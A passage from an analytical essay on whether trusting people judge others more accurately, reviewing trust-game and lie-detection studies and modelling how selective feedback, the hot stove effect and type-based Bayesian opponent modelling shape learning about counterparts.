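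Hayashi and Yosano (2005), in *Trust and Belief about Others*, objected that a choice in a prisoner's dilemma is a poor indicator of someone's general character. An honest person might defect out of fear that the other player will. They used a different game, the "game of enthronement", and could not confirm that trusting people judge better. People's assumptions about how far others have internalised social norms did predict accuracy. Hayashi and Yosano connect this to the triangle hypothesis, in which cooperators expect more variety in other people than competitors do. Someone could expect such variety with either a trusting or a suspicious prior.

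The most detailed figures from a game come from Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*. They studied 107 female first-year students in Japan, in eight groups of 11 to 16 who had spent three days together at an orientation seminar. Each student received 500 yen, about $5, and decided how much to contribute to her group. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally. The students then sat around a table and judged whether each of the others was a cooperator, meaning someone who had given at least half of her money. These are the average scores and their correlations with trust:

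| | Average | Correlation with trust | Correlation after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgments correct | 55% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Cooperators recognised (hit rate) | 53% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Defectors recognised (correct rejection rate) | 52% | −0.04 | 0.22 |

The students were barely better than chance at telling cooperators from defectors. They classified 53% of the cooperators and 48% of the defectors as cooperators, a d′ of about 0.1.

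Without controls, trusting students recognised a larger share of the cooperators in their group but not of the defectors. Trust was positively related to both recognition rates once the analysis controlled for the share of group members each student called cooperators, the actual share of cooperators in the group, and five personality traits. Hashimoto and colleagues take this as support for Yamagishi's view.

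However, the two adjusted correlations are not separate pieces of evidence. If q is the actual share of cooperators among the people a student judges, then

share she calls cooperators = q × hit rate + (1 − q) × (1 − correct rejection rate)

Once the left-hand side and q are fixed, a student who recognises one more cooperator must also mistake one fewer defector for a cooperator, so her rates of recognising cooperators and defectors must rise together. After the controls, the two rates correlate at 0.77. The last column is therefore evidence of slightly better discrimination overall, but it does not establish a separate skill at recognising defectors. Without the adjustment, trusting students were no better at recognising defectors, which is the task that matters most to someone who fears being cheated.

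The evidence that trusting people are better at telling cooperators from defectors is also weak. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted correlation with overall accuracy runs from 0.04 to 0.41 and is probably too narrow, because members of the same group judged mostly the same people. Hashimoto and colleagues also mention a 2011 working paper by Shinada, Yamagishi and Krasnow, in which high trusters were better at judging strangers' altruism from five-second video clips. All these favourable results come from Yamagishi or from researchers who have published with him.

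### Spotting liars

Carter and Weber tested the idea using lie detection. They filmed MBA students in mock interviews for a real job, telling some to answer truthfully and others to tell at least three substantial lies to make themselves more attractive candidates. Every interviewee received $20 and expected another $20 if the interviewer, supposedly an expert in lie detection, believed them. Twenty-nine judges, who had completed the trust questionnaire several days earlier, then watched eight of these interviews, four of them with liars.

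Differences in trust accounted for 24% of the variation in the judges' d′. Trust correlated at 0.54 with the number of liars caught, but at only 0.12 with the number of truthful candidates recognised, and it had no reliable relation to bias. Less trusting judges were as confident as more trusting ones when judging the liars, and were more willing to hire them. More trusting judges more often reported paying attention to fidgeting and tone of voice, which earlier research had found to be valid signs of deceit.

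Carter and Weber had predicted the difference between lies and truths. People who believe a liar often find out painfully and remember it, but they get no such clear lesson from disbelieving someone honest. By taking social risks, trusting people should therefore learn more about lies than about truths.

Their sample is too small to establish that trust is more strongly related to catching liars than to recognising truthful candidates. With 29 judges, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.21 to 0.75 for the first correlation and −0.26 to 0.47 for the second. The intervals overlap considerably, so trust could be equally related to both. The result may also depend on the particular people in the videos. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which some speakers were more believable than others whether or not they were telling the truth. With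 only four liars, one unusually believable liar could change the scores considerably.

*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) reports that large-scale replications have not supported Carter and Weber's view. In one of them, generalized trust was unrelated to accuracy and was associated only with a stronger truth bias, the tendency to believe people whether or not they are telling the truth. This bias makes a judge better at recognising truths and worse at catching lies, the reverse of the pattern in the Toronto study. The large replication deserves more weight than that study, which had 29 judges.

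The popular alternative, that manipulative people are best at spotting manipulation, has no better support. Carter and Weber cite a 1981 study by Geis and Moon in which people high in Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate and exploit others, lied convincingly but were no better than others at detecting lies.

### How well anyone can predict a stranger

Trusting people can have a large advantage only if some people are much better judges than others. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay) combined six studies in which about 700 students made almost 1,400 predictions. The students talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. The odds that a student predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected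 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). A judge who favoured neither answer would get this odds ratio by being right about 60% of the time (a d′ of about 0.5). The students themselves leaned towards predicting cooperation.

The results of the six studies varied considerably. One of Sparks and colleagues' own studies found no accuracy, with an odds ratio of 0.90, while another found an odds ratio of 4.0.

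Manson and colleagues found that guesses were no more accurate than chance when the game was a surprise. They had 105 students talk in groups of three strangers for ten minutes and then choose, for each partner, whether to keep $3 or give it up so that the partner received $6. Two thirds of the choices were cooperative. The students correctly guessed 109 of the 206 choices that others had made towards them, compared with 108 expected by chance. In 87% of cases, a student's guess about a partner matched the student's own choice towards that partner. Because the students had chosen before they guessed, either false consensus or self-justification could explain the match.

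This kind of matching can make trusting people look perceptive when most choices are cooperative, as they were here. A correlation between trust and overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence for Yamagishi's view unless the researcher analyses cooperators and defectors separately, as Hashimoto and colleagues did.

Like the study by Kikuchi and colleagues, this one used a neutral conversation followed by an unexpected game. It does not directly contradict their result, because Manson and colleagues measured psychopathic traits and did not compare high and low trusters. After controlling for students' own choices, they found that students expected more cooperation from partners with more of these traits. The students may therefore have picked up on something about their partners, perhaps charm, and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

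People detect lies about as badly as they predict cooperation. In Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), people on average judged 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies. In their later analysis of individual judges, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best judges scored about 75%, no more than expected of the luckiest guesser, and most scored close to the average. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, an analysis of more than 45,000 judgments, notes earlier findings that people differ more in how well they lie than in how well they detect lies.

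These small differences cast doubt on the Toronto result. A judge whose long-run accuracy is 54% will usually get anything from two to seven of eight interviews right, and trust can't predict that chance variation. In Carter and Weber's study, overall accuracy correlated with trust at 0.53. For the real correlation to be that strong, judges' long-run accuracy would need a standard deviation of at least ten percentage points, even if trust fully explained those differences. About one judge in six would then be right more than 64% of the time. Differences that large are hard to reconcile with Bond and DePaulo's findings, so chance probably contributed a good deal to the correlation.

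### Intelligence as a common cause

Trust and accuracy could also be correlated because a third factor, such as intelligence, produces both. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) studied cynicism, the belief that self-interest ultimately motivates all human actions. In their first experiment, participants chose a cynic over an idealist for 70% of intellectual tasks, such as solving a mathematical problem, but for only 6% of social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager.

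The belief about intellectual tasks was wrong. Among 9,197 German adults, cynicism correlated at −0.25 with a combined score for reasoning, reading, mathematics, science and computer skills. Among 879 younger Germans, ability at ages 16 to 18 correlated at −0.17 with cynicism one to seven years later. In a study of 30 countries, less competent people tended to be cynical everywhere, while competent people tended to be cynical only where their surroundings justified it, for example in countries with corrupt institutions. Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that cynicism is a safe default for people who can't judge when trust is warranted.

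This is close to Yamagishi's idea that trusting is less risky for skilled people. But the tests measured abilities such as reading and arithmetic, and someone who excels at these may still be unable to tell an honest seller from a cheat. The finding about countries also concerns how well people's trust matches their surroundings, not how well they can tell which individuals to trust.

Other studies measured trust itself and found that more intelligent people were more trusting. Sturgis, Read and Allum (2010), in *Does intelligence foster generalized trust?*, found this in two groups of Britons followed from birth. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit*, describes a study by Chris Dawson that found the same link in 24,140 adults in the United Kingdom. The link was only about half as strong among people who had experienced at least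 two of four childhood disadvantages, such as having unemployed parents. Dawson suggests that clever children in harsh surroundings have fewer opportunities to learn that cooperation is worthwhile. How much people trust may therefore depend on where they learned about others as well as on their intelligence.

Still, intelligence seems to explain little of the link between trust and accuracy. If it explained the whole link, the correlation between trust and accuracy would equal trust's correlation with intelligence multiplied by accuracy's correlation with intelligence. Suppose intelligence correlates with trust at 0.25, the size of the German result for cynicism. It would then have to correlate with accuracy at nearly 0.9 to produce the 0.22 that Hashimoto and colleagues found. If it correlated with accuracy at only 0.3, the correlation between trust and accuracy would be less than 0.08.

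The actual effect of intelligence may be close to zero. In five studies with trust games, reported in *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection*, Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz found that the ability to read trustworthiness from strangers' faces is independent of general intelligence and takes no effort. Intelligence might matter more in a conversation, which offers more to reason about than a photograph.

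Sociability could also lead to both trust and better judgment. Someone who enjoys company may meet many people, and so learn to trust them and get better at judging them, without trust itself improving their judgment. Hashimoto and colleagues controlled for extraversion along with the other personality traits, which makes this explanation less likely for their result. Carter and Weber predicted d′ from trust alone, so sociability could still explain theirs.

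### What would show that trust causes accuracy

*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020) reviews experiments in which researchers made people more suspicious and tested whether their judgment changed. Raising suspicion consistently reduced truth bias, but the results for accuracy were mixed. Several studies found little or no effect, and two found that suspicious people recognised more lies but fewer truths, as a shift of the criterion would predict.

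*Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (2021) reports a similar result. The researchers varied how much people trusted that banknotes were genuine. People with less trust caught more counterfeits but also rejected more genuine notes, with no reliable change in d′. Banknotes have no intentions and do not react to suspicion, so the experiment tests only how an expectation affects people's interpretation of fixed evidence.

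Such experiments do not refute Yamagishi's theory. Carter and Weber point out that the theory attributes the skill to experience, so it gives no reason to expect a brief change in outlook to improve someone's judgment. A proper test would have to change how people deal with strangers long enough for them to learn.

One way to test whether trusting others makes people better at telling cooperators from defectors would be to assign people at random to three groups and have them play trust games with strangers for several months. The first group would receive a bonus each time they trusted someone, so they would gain more experience but still bear the losses from betrayal. The second would play as they liked and receive selective feedback, learning only how the partners they trusted behaved. The third would also play as they liked, but the experimenter would tell them what the partners they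 refused would have done. Before and after the months of play, everyone would predict whether dozens of unfamiliar people had cooperated, and the experimenter would check the predictions against those people's known choices.

If the first group's d′ rose more than the second's, trusting behaviour would have improved discrimination. If the third group improved as much as the first, information about outcomes would be enough to produce the improvement, and a suspicious person who received it could learn equally well. If the first group improved more than the third, something else about the act of trusting, such as the pain of being betrayed, would have to explain the difference.

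These comparisons would need many more people than most existing studies had. A study with 29 participants has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.5 or larger. The same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22 would require about 160 people, and a correlation of 0.1 would require about 780. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate its size.

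A different experiment would be needed to test whether skill produces trust. All participants could practise judging strangers, with a random half getting feedback after every judgment. Both halves would have to see the same proportion of cooperators, because meeting more honest or more dishonest people might itself change their trust. If the half given feedback became better judges and then reported more trust in strangers, this would support Yamagishi's claim that people who can spot a cheat can risk trusting others.

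## How trusting and distrustful agents learn from different evidence

Yamagishi assumes that trusting people gain experience with strangers that suspicious people miss. Selective feedback can produce this difference even if both groups reason equally well, because someone who turns a stranger away rarely finds out how that stranger would have behaved.

### Why suspicion can go uncorrected

Suppose a buyer meets a new seller every week, and each seller wants €100 in advance for goods that the buyer values at €200. The buyer gains €100 if the seller delivers and loses €100 if not, so it breaks even on average when the chance of delivery is 0.5. If the buyer estimates that chance at 0.5 or more, it pays, sees whether the goods arrive and updates its estimate. If its estimate is lower, it doesn't pay, so it learns nothing and its estimate stays the same.

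Consider two such buyers, whose priors each carry the weight of four past deals. The suspicious buyer's prior counts one good deal and three bad ones, for an estimate of 0.25. The trusting buyer's counts three good deals and one bad one, for an estimate of 0.75. (Statisticians would write these priors as Beta(1, 3) and Beta(3, 1).)

If 70% of sellers deliver, paying earns an average of €40 a week. The suspicious buyer never pays, so it never sees whether sellers would deliver, and its estimate of the chance that they would is still 0.25 after a thousand sellers. Its prior is not especially strong. If it could see what the refused sellers would have done, it would need only about five, on average, to raise its estimate to 0.5.

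If only 30% of sellers deliver, the trusting buyer's expectation is wrong, but paying sellers produces the evidence that corrects it. Three betrayals in a row lower the estimate from 3/4 to 3/5, then 3/6, then 3/7, which is below the threshold, so the buyer stops paying. This takes longer if some sellers deliver in between. On average, the buyer stops after 7.5 deals and loses €300 in total.

This corrects the buyer's decision but not its forecast. The buyer stops as soon as its estimate falls below 0.5, so the estimate stays between 3/7 and 1/2, although the true rate is 0.3. The suspicious buyer's forecast of 0.25 is more accurate for this population, but only by luck, because it isn't based on any evidence.

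Selective feedback can also preserve mistakes about particular kinds of counterpart, which affects discrimination between honest and dishonest ones. A buyer who believes that sellers with few photographs are cheats will refuse them all and never discover that they are as honest as the rest. If the same buyer mistakes friendliness for a sign of honesty, it will pay friendly sellers and eventually learn that it was wrong. Its mistakes about which traits signal dishonesty therefore tend to last longer than its mistakes about which traits signal honesty.

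### Bad luck and the hot stove effect

A trusting buyer can also stop too early. It stops once betrayals outnumber deliveries by three. Even if 70% of sellers deliver, the chance that this ever happens is (0.3/0.7)³, or about 8%, including a 2.7% chance that the first three sellers all fail to deliver. A buyer who has stopped sees no further deliveries, so its estimate never recovers. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because an overoptimistic buyer keeps paying, and later deals lower its estimate.

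Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. They showed that repeating whatever has worked so far can lead to avoiding risky or new options, even without the dislike of risk or change that people often use to explain such avoidance.

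A learner can become biased against an option without giving it up completely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of one. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The final average is expected to be −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative one. If the first two trials average +1, ten more trials are expected to reduce the average to 1/6. If they average −1, the single extra trial is expected to raise it only to −2/3. The bias is larger for options with more variable payoffs, so learners tend to underestimate an erratic counterpart more than a steady one who is equally good on average.

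This learner takes a simple average and ignores how few trials it is based on. Denrell also examines Bayesian learners, who allow for the number of trials and know how the options they might face vary in value. Their final beliefs are correct on average, but when values and payoffs are normally distributed, more than half of these learners end up with a belief below the average value of the options. Those with a bad first impression gather little further evidence and mostly keep that impression, while some of those with a good first impression later revise it downwards. So even if most people are somewhat pessimistic about strangers, this does not by itself prove that they reason badly.

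### Fetchenhauer and Dunning's feedback experiment

*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether selective feedback could explain why people underestimate how trustworthy strangers are. PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* reports that 120 participants played a trust game with €7.50, which grew to €30 if they handed it over. The other person could then share the €30 equally or keep it. Someone interested only in the average payoff should hand over the money if the chance of repayment is above 0.5, the same threshold as the buyer's.

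Participants first estimated what percentage of people would prove trustworthy. They then watched 56 short videos, each of a different person, and decided after each whether to trust that person with the money. The experimenters gave three kinds of feedback:

- **No feedback:** participants never learned what anyone in the videos had done.
- **Conditional feedback:** they learned what a person had done only if they had trusted that person.
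- **Unconditional feedback:** they learned what every person had done, including those they had refused.

After the last video, they estimated the percentage again.

Participants expected only 52% of the people in the videos to be trustworthy, but 80% were. Paying participants for accurate estimates did not reduce the error. Those who received unconditional feedback raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. People in the other two groups did not notice that they had been too pessimistic. Dunning and colleagues note that higher expectations led people to trust more and to profit from it. At a repayment rate of 80%, trusting returns €12 on average, compared with €7.50 for keeping the money.

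Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues later wrote in *Trust as a personal resource* that unconditional feedback made the bias vanish. The original abstract says only that the feedback reduced the bias. That fits PsyBlog's figures better, since the gap shrank from 28 percentage points to nine.

The experiment provides good evidence that people become less pessimistic when they see how everyone behaves. It is less clear that missing information alone kept the conditional group pessimistic. Suppose a participant initially expected 52% of people to repay, with a prior worth ten past observations, and trusted half of the people in the videos. About 22 of those 28 people would have repaid, and Bayes' rule would have raised the estimate to about 72%, as high as the average in the group that saw everything. Missing information could have kept a participant at 52% only if they trusted very few people,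 just as only agents who refuse almost everyone fail to learn in the threshold model.

Participants may have credited their own judgment when someone repaid them. If they assumed that everyone they had refused would have kept the money, they would have counted 22 trustworthy people out of 56, or 39%. A participant who only half believed this would have ended up close to the initial estimate. Comparing participants who trusted many people with those who trusted few would help separate the two explanations. If missing information was the main cause, only the first group's estimates should have risen.

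Long experience outside the laboratory does not seem to remove the pessimism either. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report results from the same trust game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank. In every seminar, the managers underestimated by at least 15% how many people would repay. However, managers mostly deal with people they will meet again, so little of their experience may apply to anonymous strangers.

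### Giving the same evidence different weight

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players see what the other side did even when they defected. Suspicious players get feedback in every round, so differences in learning must come from something other than missing feedback. Gill and Rosokha (2020), in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studied learning in this game with 394 people at Purdue University. Each person played 25 repeated games, against a randomly chosen opponent each time. After every round, the game had a one in four chance of ending.

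Participants picked one of ten strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting, and a computer played it for them. They saw the opponent's moves but not the opponent's strategy. In the first and last games, they stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy. The experimenters paid them for accuracy using a quadratic scoring rule, which works on the same principle as the Brier score. When both players cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48 points per round, depending on the version of the game. In every version, a player who defected against a cooperator received 50 points and the cooperator received 12. When both defected, each received 25.

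Participants' initial beliefs were fairly accurate, even though nobody had played against anyone yet. When cooperation was worth 32 points, 68% of participants chose strategies that began by defecting, and people expected too much cooperation. When it was worth 48 points, 30% chose such strategies, and people expected slightly too little. By the 25th game, expectations had become more accurate in all three versions. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, also found generally accurate beliefs in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, though people were somewhat pessimistic early on in games of uncertain length.

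Initial expectations still had some influence after 24 games. Between two participants who made the same initial choice and met equally cooperative opponents in equally long games, an initial gap of ten percentage points in expected cooperation shrank to about four.

Participants had also answered a trust questionnaire. Their answers did not predict their beliefs or behaviour in the first game, which is surprising if such questionnaires measure the level of a prior. By the last game, though, more trusting people expected more cooperation, by 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation of trust. Gill and Rosokha attribute this to how people reacted to their previous opponent. The table shows how much a participant's own cooperation changed, in percentage points, for each ten-point change in how cooperative that opponent's strategy was. High and low trust mean one standard deviation above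 and below the average.

| | Previous opponent more cooperative than the median | Previous opponent less cooperative than the median |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Low trust** | 0.2 | 1.4 |

High-trust participants responded more strongly to differences among cooperative opponents, and low-trust participants to differences among uncooperative ones. These effects are small, and they are effects on behaviour rather than beliefs. Someone who meets a defector might cooperate less out of anger, without expecting the next opponent to be any worse. Gill and Rosokha asked about beliefs only twice, so they could not observe how each opponent changed those beliefs.

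### Whether unequal weighting harms accuracy

If low-trust and high-trust people do weigh the same evidence in opposite ways, at least one group is weighing it wrongly, because the correct weights depend on how cooperative and uncooperative counterparts behave, not on the observer's outlook. Evidence for and against cooperation can still deserve unequal weight. In the example of the bicycle's repair record, refusing to produce the record divides the odds of cooperation by three, while producing it only doubles them.

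Consistently giving evidence the wrong weight does more lasting damage than a wrong prior, because more evidence does not correct it. If 70 of 100 sellers deliver, a buyer who counts each betrayal as half a betrayal records 70 good deals and 15 bad ones, and with more deals its estimate of the delivery rate will settle near 0.82. A buyer who instead counts each delivery as half a delivery records 35 good deals and 30 bad ones, and its estimate would settle near 0.54 if it kept seeing outcomes.

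Under selective feedback, however, discounting betrayals also makes a buyer less likely to give up after bad luck. All three buyers below start with an estimate of 0.75 and stop paying when their estimate falls below 0.5:

| Buyer's prior and weighting | Chance of ever stopping if 70% deliver | Average deals before stopping if 30% deliver | Eventual estimate if 70% deliver and the buyer keeps paying |
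|---|---|---|---|
| Three good deals, one bad | 8% | 7.5 | 0.70 |
| Six good deals, two bad | 1.4% | 12.5 | 0.70 |
| Three good deals, one bad, with each new betrayal counted as half | 0.4% | 50 | 0.82 |

The third buyer hardly ever abandons an honest market, but it loses an average of €2,000 before leaving a dishonest one. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning protects against rejecting good options too soon but makes people more likely to persist with bad ones. For prediction, a stronger prior seems the better of the two ways to slow learning, because it does not distort the estimate in the long run.

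One-sided learning can sometimes improve accuracy in other tasks. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* tested how people rank a set of items by comparing pairs. With partial feedback, simulated learners did best if they revised their estimate of only one item in each pair, always the winner or always the loser. Of 128 people, 64 showed an extreme lean towards updating winners and 15 towards updating losers. People's learning was less one-sided with full feedback. But a ranking depends only on which item is better, so it can be correct even if every individual estimate is wrong, whereas an agent deciding whether to pay a seller needs an accurate probability.

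People do not always give more weight to bad news, either. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, participants played repeated trust games with one partner who returned a lot and another who returned little, until both switched to returning a medium amount. Participants then invested more in the partner who had improved, but did not invest less in the one who had got worse. By contrast, *Interacting with fallible AI* cites several studies in which people lost trust faster than they regained it. In its own experiment, people worked with an AI system that made errors for a period. Afterwards, the joint performance of the people and the AI returned to its earlier level, but people's stated trust in the system did not.

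### Getting the missing evidence

The simplest remedy for selective feedback is to trust a few counterparts with small amounts, whatever the current estimate. Suppose the suspicious buyer, who starts at 0.25, places ten trial orders with different sellers. If six or more deliver, its estimate reaches 0.5 and it starts placing regular orders. This happens 85% of the time if 70% of sellers are reliable, but only 5% of the time if 30% are. The trials cost money, but keeping the orders small limits the loss.

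Small orders may not reveal how sellers behave when more is at stake. A seller who reliably delivers goods worth €10 might keep a €100 payment without delivering, and in Evans and Krueger's experiment people did reciprocate less often when the temptation was greater. The buyer could gradually increase the size of its orders, but each increase would go beyond what the earlier orders tested.

Old trials also become less informative if sellers change. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, model an extreme case in which each accepted opportunity makes the decision-maker's information more precise, but a single rejection returns it to a baseline level. Knowledge probably fades more slowly in most markets, but a buyer who has stayed away for a year would still need some new trials.

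An agent can also watch how a counterpart treats others, which avoids the risk of trusting it. Unconditional feedback in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment was similar, because it showed participants everyone's choice, including the choices of people to whom they had given nothing. But in ordinary life an onlooker sees only the deals that others chose to make. If a careful friend buys only from sellers who seem reliable and 90% of them deliver, someone who picks sellers at random should expect a lower rate. A seller may also treat a regular customer better than a stranger.

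Hearing about others' dealings is easier than watching them, but second-hand accounts can have too much influence. Zarolia, Weisbuch and McRae (2017) gave people descriptions of their partners' behaviour before or during trust games. Participants responded to how their partners treated them, but the descriptions kept affecting their decisions, even when read only once. Relying on a description is reasonable when it contains information that the games do not, but a false description could keep misleading people who have better evidence of their own.

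Shared records, such as customer reviews, combine the experience of many agents. Suppose a hundred trusting buyers enter a market in which only 30% of sellers deliver. If each buyer learns alone, they make about 750 deals in total before they all stop buying. If they take turns and record every result in a shared file, they all stop after an average of 7.5 deals in total.

In a market where 70% of sellers deliver, sharing evidence has a drawback. Buyers who learn alone make separate mistakes, so about eight in a hundred eventually give up and the rest keep buying. If they share a file, there is a 92% chance that nobody gives up and an 8% chance that everybody does, leaving no buyer to discover the mistake.

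Records of individual sellers have the same problem. Denrell notes that if customers avoid products with poor reviews, and only buyers write reviews, bad reviews last longer than good ones. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this the collective hot stove effect. A seller who delivers 70% of the time has a 9% chance of failing its first two customers. Buyers who look only at the average rating will then see a success rate of zero and stay away. A buyer who adds the two failures to a prior of three good deals and one bad one estimates a success rate of 0.5 and may still try the seller, but a buyer with the suspicious prior of 0.25 estimates 1/6. A platform could gather new evidence by sending a few randomly chosen customers to poorly rated sellers and refunding them if the goods don't arrive, so that the customers don't lose money.

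## How an agent's own moves limit what it can infer about the other side

Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma get feedback in every round, even when they defect. But the counterpart is partly responding to the agent's own moves, and the agent sees responses only to the moves it makes. For example, an agent that never defects does not find out how its counterpart would have responded to a defection.

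### Modelling a counterpart by type

Programs that meet unfamiliar opponents often use type-based modelling, which works in four steps:

1. List the types the counterpart might be, each of which must give a probability for every possible next move, whatever has happened so far.
2. Assign each type a prior probability.
3. After each round, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the probability the type gave to the counterpart's actual move.
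4. Choose the move with the highest expected payoff, given these probabilities.

Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy introduced a general version in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015). They named it Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, after the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced types into game theory, and the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation it uses for planning. "Ad hoc" means that the agents have arranged nothing beforehand. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, give the formula for the fourth step. For two players and a fixed number of rounds, it amounts to

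E(a) = Σ P(type) × P(b | type) × [u(a, b) + V(a, b)]

where the sum runs over every type and every move b that the counterpart could make. E(a) is the expected payoff of the agent's move a, P(type) is the posterior from the third step, and u(a, b) is the agent's payoff in this round. V(a, b) is the best expected payoff from the remaining rounds of the plan, which the agent finds by adding a and b to the history, updating the posterior and applying the formula again.

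V includes the updated posterior, so HBA needs no separate instruction to experiment. If a move would reveal the counterpart's type, and knowing it would improve later payoffs, the formula already includes that gain.

### Three types and a short record

Suppose an agent takes over a trading account from a predecessor. The payoffs are those of the exchange of caps, from 3 points for defecting alone down to 0 for cooperating alone. The agent thinks the counterpart either always cooperates, always defects or plays tit-for-tat. It can see only the last few rounds, in which both sides made the same move every time.

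If both sides cooperated, the record rules out a counterpart that always defects. It gives no evidence between the other two types, because tit-for-tat and a player who always cooperates both answer cooperation with cooperation. If both sides defected, the record rules out a counterpart that always cooperates, but tit-for-tat and a player who always defects look the same. The table shows what a trusting and a suspicious agent would conclude:

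| | Trusting agent | Suspicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior** | | |
| Always cooperates | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Always defects | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **After mutual cooperation** | | |
| Always cooperates | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| **After mutual defection** | | |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Always defects | 0.17 | 0.67 |

These posteriors would be the same after five rounds or five hundred. Every observed move had a probability of one under both remaining types, so the odds between them remain at the prior odds. Both agents can still predict the counterpart's next move perfectly, as long as they keep playing as the predecessor did.

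If an agent's predecessor always defected, a complete record would help the agent tell tit-for-tat from a player who always defects, because tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round. After unbroken cooperation, a complete record would not help, because tit-for-tat and a player who always cooperates would have made the same moves. Occasional mistakes by the counterpart would not distinguish these two types either if both make them equally often, but a mistake by the agent's own side would, because it would show how the counterpart reacts to a different move.

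### What one trial move reveals

If both players have only defected so far, an agent can cooperate once to test whether the other is playing tit-for-tat or always defects. The agent gets 0 in that round instead of 1, because even tit-for-tat is still copying the agent's previous defection. In the next round, tit-for-tat cooperates and a player who always defects does not. The agent has to choose its own move in that round before seeing the other player's, and a cautious agent defects again.

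If the counterpart always defects, the agent loses one point in the trial. If the counterpart plays tit-for-tat, the agent can cooperate from then on and earn 2 points in most rounds instead of 1. With N rounds left, the agent then gains N − 2 points in total, including the point it gains by defecting in the last round. With three or more rounds left, the trial therefore raises the agent's expected score if the probability of tit-for-tat is above 1/(N − 1). With two rounds left, the probability must be above one half, and with one round left, the trial never raises the expected score.

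| Rounds left | Probability of tit-for-tat above which a trial pays |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.01 |

The trusting agent, at 0.83, should try cooperating even if only two rounds remain, while the suspicious agent, at 0.33, should do so only if at least five remain. A suspicious prior therefore makes an agent less likely to collect the evidence that could correct it, as it did for the buyer who never paid in advance. Unlike the buyer, this agent sees a result in every round and may take the steady run of defections as proof that it was right. Kelley and Stahelski thought competitors make this mistake when they provoke others to compete.

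The opposite trial, defecting once after a record of unbroken cooperation, can do much more damage. Suppose 100 rounds remain and the agent adds a fourth type to its list, a counterpart that cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. After its single defection, the agent cooperates until the replies reveal the type, and then chooses its best steady response. Leaving aside the temptation to defect in the final round, the totals are:

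| Counterpart | Agent keeps cooperating | Agent defects once as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 200 | 299 |
| Tit-for-tat | 200 | 199 |
| Grim trigger | 200 | 100 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect in the round after the agent's test defection, so the agent has to cooperate again and wait another round to learn which one it is facing. If it is grim trigger, the agent now knows this for certain but has lost half of what it would have earned without the test.

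If the three types are equally likely, the test yields 199.3 points on average, slightly less than cooperating throughout would. If the agent doesn't consider grim trigger and thinks the other two types are equally likely, it expects 249 points and runs the test. Which types the agent considers can therefore affect its decision as much as the probabilities it assigns them.

Testing whether a partner would retaliate gains points only if the partner always cooperates, and only because the agent then exploits it. An agent that intends to keep cooperating loses nothing by not knowing whether its partner would retaliate, but one that keeps defecting loses about a point per round if it mistakes a tit-for-tat partner for one that always defects.

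A test may also fail to identify the other side's type. In one example from Albrecht and colleagues, there are two possible types, and both cooperate as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, one type starts defecting permanently with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the types start out equally likely and the agent's first defection ends cooperation for good, the probability of the less forgiving type rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. It can't rise further, because the two types behave identically once they defect permanently.

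### The study of priors over types

A few moves often identify the type, so the prior could matter only briefly. In their study of prior beliefs, Albrecht and colleagues tested this on 78 repeated games in which two players each have two moves and rank the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. These are all the games of this kind, if games that differ only in how the players and moves are named count as the same. Both players prefer the same outcome in 21 of the games and different outcomes in the other 57.

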